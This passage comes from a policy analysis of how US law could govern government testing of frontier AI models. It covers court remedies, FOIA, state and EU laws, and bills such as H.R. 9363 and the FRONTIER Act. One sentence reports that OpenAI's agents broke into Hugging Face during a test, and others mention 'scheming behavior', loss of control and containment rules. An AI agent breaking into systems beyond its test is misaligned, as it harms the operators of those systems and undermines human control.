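Court cases are slow compared with the sale of AI models. Lin's first order came 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a court. If Anthropic had sued over Fable 5 on the day of the shutdown and won an order as quickly, the order would have come only one day before the Commerce Department withdrew the controls. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide its case. Courts also tend to dismiss a suit as moot once officials withdraw the action being challenged, although a company can argue that the officials are likely to repeat it.

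Secret evidence is another obstacle, because a judge can read classified documents without showing them to the company, which then can't correct errors in them. In the Pentagon case, Michael's memo claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic learned of the memo only after it sued, and then explained that it had no such access. According to Lin, the government dropped the claim. The memo was unclassified, and the government filed its entire record publicly. If the NSA had made a similar mistake in a classified assessment, the company might never have found out.

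A developer that wins in court may be able to stop the pressure, but it probably won't recover the sales it lost in the meantime. The APA doesn't allow damages, and in 2022 the Supreme Court refused to let people seek damages from federal officials who retaliate against their speech. State officials are easier to sue but often have immunity. After the NRA won in the Supreme Court, a lower court dismissed its claim against Vullo in July 2025 because the law had not been clear enough when Vullo acted.

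Developers may also worry about how the government, as their customer, will react to a court challenge. The outside supporters who filed briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit include former judges, retired military officers and Catholic theologians, but no rival AI developer under its own name. Employees of OpenAI and Google signed "in their personal capacities", and trade associations filed on behalf of the industry. Rivals may have stayed quiet because they hoped to take over Anthropic's business, but they also had their own contracts to protect.

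Even before a company wins, its lawsuit can help by making officials say exactly what they are threatening. Hegseth's post appeared to ban military contractors from all business with Anthropic, so a contractor that read only the post would have had good reason to drop the company completely. But according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, Justice Department lawyers said in Lin's court that contractors could keep using Claude for other customers, and sometimes even to write software for the Pentagon.

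### What the public can do about weak testing

These remedies are available only to someone whom officials have pressured or excluded. A person who thinks the government tested a model badly usually has no injury that a court will recognise. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors challenged the FDA's decision to relax its rules on an abortion drug that they didn't prescribe. The Supreme Court held unanimously that they lacked standing because the link between the decision and any harm to them was too speculative. A hospital that fears an AI-assisted attack would face the same objection, and its case would be weaker because the government had not relaxed any rule.

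The public can at least sue for records under the Freedom of Information Act, because a refused request is enough for standing. The agency then has to justify each exemption to a judge, who can read the disputed pages in private and order the release of any part that isn't exempt. This gives Protect Democracy a real chance of getting at least some of the testing framework, which officials have already gone over with many companies. But judges rarely overrule the government on what would harm national security.

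The government can also easily withhold records from voluntary testing for commercial reasons. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could keep secret the safety information that the nuclear operators' institute had voluntarily given it, if the institute would not normally make that information public. The judges worried that the institute would otherwise stop sharing its reports, and AI developers could make the same argument. The commercial exemption covers information a company supplied but not government testers' own findings, and a test report usually contains both. The Freedom of Information Act can't provide a report if no test took place. It also doesn't reach the records of the president's closest advisers, so moving testing officials to the White House could put some documents out of reach, depending on which office holds them.

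After an attack, a victim would at least have an injury and could sue the developer, whose liability would depend mostly on state law. A claim against the government for careless testing would be harder because federal law bars claims over decisions that it leaves to an official's judgement. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine alleged that officials had licensed it without first obtaining test data that the law required. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead because officials have no discretion to skip a mandatory step. Federal law contains no comparable step for a frontier model, so an official who decided not to test one would have broken no duty that a victim could sue over.

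## When a statute would serve safety better, and when it would not

Congress could require the government to test frontier models. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on frontier models, but these mainly make developers assess their own models, publish plans and report problems. None requires a government to test a model before release.

### What existing laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outsiders took part, though a company can meet this last requirement by stating that no outsider tested the model.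 They must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in immediate danger.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators passed a version in June 2025 that would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals that version and aims instead "to create more transparency". The duties are now close to California's, but companies have only 72 hours to report an incident.

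The EU AI Act goes further. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, carries "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can demand access and run its own tests if the developer's documents don't show whether it has complied, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk. It can then restrict the model or order a recall. But the Commission doesn't have to run any tests, and those it ran would usually come after release.

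| | What the developer must do | Who enforces it | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 | Government testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Publish a risk plan and model reports; report incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force | None |
| **RAISE Act** | Much the same, with faster incident reports | State attorney general; a new office in the financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | None |
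| **EU AI Act** | Test the model, reduce risks, report incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Optional for the Commission |
| **American testing agreements** | Nothing that a law requires | Nobody | None | In operation | Yes, if the developer agrees |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour, while the maximum European fine for the same company would be $600 million. A California fine would probably worry such a company mostly because of the publicity.

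Under the voluntary agreements, government testers can find flaws the developer missed, while California gets only the developer's own account. But these laws apply to a developer whether or not it wants government testing, and SB 53 also makes large developers report on risks from models they use only inside the company, which tests tied to a release can miss. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that companies also tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

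The state laws may not last. The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026), and several bills in Congress would override state laws on frontier AI.

### A legal basis for the American centre

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, is the bill that would change least. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 in June 2026, the latest step reported. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would set up the testing centre by statute, inside NIST, and authorise $20 million a year. Testing would remain voluntary, and the centre would have no power to make or enforce rules.

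Transformer reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the section of its website that described the newest testing agreements. A department can't remove a statute that way, and it would need Congress to change the centre's legal purposes. The bill would also give the centre's director a seat in White House discussions of AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That might have made the centre harder to ignore in June, when officials restricted Anthropic's models.

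The bill would not have protected Collin Burns, because it gives the director no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. It also does not guarantee public reports. It says the director "may" publish an evaluation, so a director under pressure from the White House could lawfully publish none. The bill does require a public definition of the AI systems the centre covers, which Executive Order 14409 does not.

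The bill would also only authorise the $20 million a year, and Congress would still have to appropriate it. Roll Call (2026) reported that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure. The bill might help more with staff, because it would let the centre pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president earns. That is still far below what a leading AI company can offer.

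A similar Senate bill from Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would also create a centre at NIST. A summary on congress.wiki describes most of its activities as voluntary. A 269-page House draft, the Great American AI Act, would have given the centre $300 million over three years and the job of licensing private auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years. Most Democrats thought that provision too broad, so the sponsors began to move parts of the draft as separate bills.

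Any of these measures could pass as part of the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. The fiscal 2026 version contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their fiscal 2027 versions (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), and Congress was still working on the bill in early December. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

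### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July with four co-sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the bill's referral to two committees on July 23. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam had pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

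The bill's duties increase with a company's size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model. Those that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also have to publish a risk plan and pay for a yearly audit. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier could see internal records at any time and would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophe to the Commerce Secretary. The bill does not require any role for government testers.

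The secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new written finding. In each order, the secretary would have to explain the basis for it and what would end it. The developer could ask for a hearing, see all the information behind the order and make the secretary justify it.

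This would have helped Anthropic in June. Lutnick's letter took Fable 5 off the market without giving specific reasons or conditions for its return. Under the bill, the company would have had notice and a chance to fix the problem before any order, unless the secretary explained in writing why there was no time. Once an order was issued, Anthropic could have applied immediately to have it lifted, and Lutnick would have had to answer within 14 days. Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days. On the public evidence, Amazon's finding also seems well short of the bill's threshold.

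The courts couldn't review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except on claims that the law itself was unconstitutional. A secretary could therefore keep a model off the market for 45 days, let the order lapse and never defend it to a judge. If the model earned its revenue evenly over four months, the developer would lose more than a third of it. The secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but the developer still wouldn't recover the lost revenue. A better bill would let a judge review a provisional order within days.

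The clause that makes these orders the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a model is also weak, because it covers only restrictions based at least in substantial part on imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who want to avoid the bill's safeguards would have a reason to give a different justification. Lutnick's letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and a later secretary could argue that the clause doesn't cover export controls imposed for that reason. The clause probably wouldn't have affected the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic either, since that began with a contract dispute.

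The FRONTIER Act would settle only part of the argument in June about what makes a model dangerous. It covers help with weapons that "is not publicly available", which favours Anthropic's view that officials should ask what a model adds. But its exception for public information doesn't cover information that people can get only from another AI model, so officials could still act against a dangerous ability that several competing models shared.

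The bill would also stop states from making their own rules requiring developers to disclose risks, accept audits or report incidents. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as targets. States couldn't require developers to hand over models for testing either, and because the bill doesn't require it, no American government would. State attorneys general could still sue under the federal law, but not while the US attorney general had a case against the same company over the same violation. So a friendly administration could protect a developer, at least for a time, by suing it first and pursuing the case weakly.

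### Making the tests compulsory

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require government evaluation. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in an Energy Department programme before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update says the bill covers risks including loss of control, attacks on infrastructure, "scheming behavior" and serious erosion of civil liberties or competition. The civil liberties and competition risks are so broad that an official could use them to question almost any successful product. No committee vote on the bill has been reported.

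The Energy Department has some advantages as a tester: it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and large supercomputers, and its mission conflicts less with safety than the Commerce Department's, which is to promote economic growth. Transformer reports that some House members have discussed moving the existing centre to the Energy Department, the State Department or the Pentagon. The Pentagon would be a poor choice after its dispute with Anthropic, because developers would have to give unprotected models to the department that had punished one of them.

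Congress could require testing without giving the testers a veto. For example, a law could require developers to hand over each major model, with its safeguards off, 21 days before release. The developer could release the model on day 22 whatever the result, even if the government had not finished testing. The law would punish developers only for withholding a model. Testers who found something alarming could tell the company at once. If the company refused to act, officials could ask for an emergency order, but they would need strong evidence to get it.

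Such a law would need more money than any current bill guarantees. If six developers each released a major model every two months, the centre would have 36 models to test in a year. A team that spent three weeks on each could test 17, so the centre would need three teams even if none fell behind. Without them, compulsory testing could become a formality, and companies could advertise that they had passed a government test required by law.

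Anthropic has called for a statutory process for government decisions about releasing models. The company has an obvious interest in such a process because it lost 18 days of sales, and large developers can more easily handle procedures that would burden small ones. But safeguards such as requiring the government to give reasons and allowing the developer to reply would protect other developers too.

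Britain has debated a similar change for longer. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and give the British institute more independence from ministers. Successive governments have put the bill off, and Britain still had no such law in December 2026.

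A British law would help if a company didn't want to cooperate, because Parliament could make access for UK AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain. It would help less in a dispute like September's with the White House. A developer caught between the two governments could delay its British launch, or do what Washington wanted and pay a British fine. An agreement with Washington that protects British testers' access is probably more urgent. H.R. 9363 would expressly let the American centre share information with similar bodies in friendly countries, but it wouldn't stop a president from objecting to a particular test.

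### Who should do the checking

Private auditors could share the work with government testers. Dean Ball's proposed law would have them check the developers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes how such audits could work. Ball is one of the paper's many co-authors, not all of whom endorse every claim in it. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions, because a test of one model can miss all of these.

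Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second, a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more internal information. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to do that in practice, so a law that required it now would only produce certificates that nobody should trust.

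The developer would usually choose and pay its auditor, which would give the auditor a reason to be lenient. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the industry. Industry funding need not compromise the body's independence. Listed companies fund the accounting board through compulsory fees, and a federal regulator approves its budget. A body that relied on voluntary contributions would be much easier to intimidate, because an unhappy developer could stop paying.

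The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers and check their independence, but its standard is vague. Verifiers would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. One might accept a small chance of disaster because the model would speed up medical research, while another might reject the same model. The bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed wilful misconduct, though a careless verifier could still lose its licence. Outside certification did little in the chemical industry, where the code set no target, so a law that relies on auditors has to specify what they should check.

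The Federation of American Scientists proposes federally funded research centres as assessors for the classified tests under Executive Order 14409. These are non-profit organisations that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Officials would still make the final decision. The centres don't depend on developers for money because their contracts restrict outside work, but the ones that the federation names do depend on the Pentagon, which sponsors them. They could probably find technical mistakes in the NSA's test, but they would be less convincing in a dispute between the Pentagon and a developer.

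The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A water system operator could then see whether it qualified, even if it was not already a customer of a leading developer. This fits well with Tillipman's proposal for a public testing method with a classified annex. The administration could adopt both ideas now without a statute, but a later administration could drop them as easily.

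Congress could also act through government purchasing. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October bill that would have the defence secretary write reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The bill would give some public, legal basis to the pressure that agencies can already apply through individual contracts, but it would not cover developers that don't want Pentagon contracts.

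### The case against a statute

Opponents are right that AI laws can become outdated quickly. The 10²⁶ threshold measures computing rather than danger, and a more efficient company might build a dangerous model that falls below it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but only Congress could put it into effect. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold but not lower it. That would protect small companies from a gradual expansion of the rules, but a dangerous model below the threshold could stay outside the law until Congress acted.

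A statute should set the duty and leave the tests to people who can change them. H.R. 9363 does this fairly well by letting the centre publish and update its own definition of covered systems. The FRONTIER Act requires a yearly review of its rules for risk plans. If Congress waits until the industry settles, as Wu's argument would suggest, it may end up writing the law in a panic. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that nothing might happen until "some scary thing happens" and there was sudden interest in strengthening the centre.

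A law could also entrench the largest companies, which have the lawyers to shape its details and the money to comply. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reply that the bill applies its heaviest duties only to the biggest spenders and, as Rep. Obernolte's office put it, lets smaller innovators "spend their time building new technologies". This answers the complaint about cost better than the one about influence, because the same few companies will know the most about any proposed test and officials will need their advice. Public comment on draft rules would at least let a smaller competitor or a security researcher object, which they couldn't do when the White House showed the secret framework to selected companies.

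The best reason to keep part of the system voluntary may be that companies might be less candid with testers under a statute. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it can't easily make an engineer mention which part of the safeguard seems weak. Anthropic gave testers early prototypes and documents about its safeguards' known weaknesses. A company that expected such documents to appear in an enforcement case would ask its lawyers before sending anything, and might stop writing its doubts down.

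House Science Committee members approved a strong protection against this in H.R. 9363. The centre would need a company's consent to publish what the company gave it, and no government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. The protection is arguably too strong. If a developer's documents revealed an urgent danger and the developer refused to act, officials might be unable to rely on those documents. An exception for emergency orders would solve this but make developers somewhat less candid. The clause also wouldn't have prevented the June shutdown, because the warning came from Amazon and went to the White House, not from Anthropic to the centre.

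In May 2026, when the White House was considering compulsory review, Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued against a permanent power to block models. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) uses China as its example. Beijing began making internet platforms register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public AI services in 2023. Regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's politics. Loesel argued that American reviews could similarly expand from cyber weapons to why a model disagreed with government policy, and preferred to continue voluntary testing at CAISI.

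The danger is real, but events soon weakened the argument for relying on voluntary testing to avoid it. Five weeks after Loesel wrote, the government used existing export-control powers to take Fable 5 off the market, although Anthropic had taken part in voluntary testing since 2024. Without a testing law, officials could still block a model, and they could do so with no published criteria, no hearing and very little court review. A statute would reduce the danger Loesel describes if it replaced this power with a narrower one, but would increase it if it merely added another. The clause that makes emergency orders the only lawful way to block a model therefore matters as much as the orders themselves.

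Even good safeguards depend on officials obeying them. Federal law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 of them without doing so. A judge later ruled that this was unlawful but didn't reinstate them. A fixed term for the testing centre's director would therefore make removal slower and more embarrassing but wouldn't prevent it. It would still have been worth having in April, when officials replaced Burns after four days without explaining why to Congress.

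A legal power to stop a model should expire, so that officials have to justify it again. An expiry date suits the testing centre less well, because Congress can miss a renewal deadline without meaning to. The 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 despite support in both parties. H.R. 9363 would end the centre's statutory basis after five years unless Congress renewed it. A required review at that point would be safer for the centre than automatic expiry.

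### Which functions need a law

A function needs a law when the company or official it most needs to constrain is the one most likely to refuse. It can stay voluntary when its value depends on goodwill or on being able to change quickly, as long as a law protects the people who cooperate.

| Function | Law or voluntary | Why, and with what safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| **Access to major models before release** | Law | A reluctant developer can now refuse; the testers should have a fixed deadline, after which the developer may release |
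| **Choice of tests** | Testers' discretion | Tests go out of date in months; the general method should be public |
| **Prototypes, internal documents and engineers' advice** | Voluntary | Compulsion would make companies guarded; the law should protect confidentiality |
| **Stopping or restricting a model** | Law only | Officials can misuse this power most easily; it needs written reasons, a hearing, review by a judge within days and an expiry date |
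| **Choosing trusted partners** | Law for the criteria | Early access is valuable; rejected applicants should get reasons and an appeal |
| **Publishing which models the government tested, and when** | Law | Officials have already stopped voluntary reports; technical details can stay secret |
| **Reporting serious incidents** | Law | Companies have reason to hide them; California already requires reports |
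| **The centre's purpose, budget and director** | Law | Officials changed the first and third at will; a fixed term and notice to Congress would slow them down |
| **Outside checks on the NSA's test** | Voluntary at first, then law | The NSA could start now; a statute would stop a later director from ending the checks |
| **Joint work with foreign testers** | Voluntary, with legal permission | Methods and partners change; officials who block it should give written reasons |
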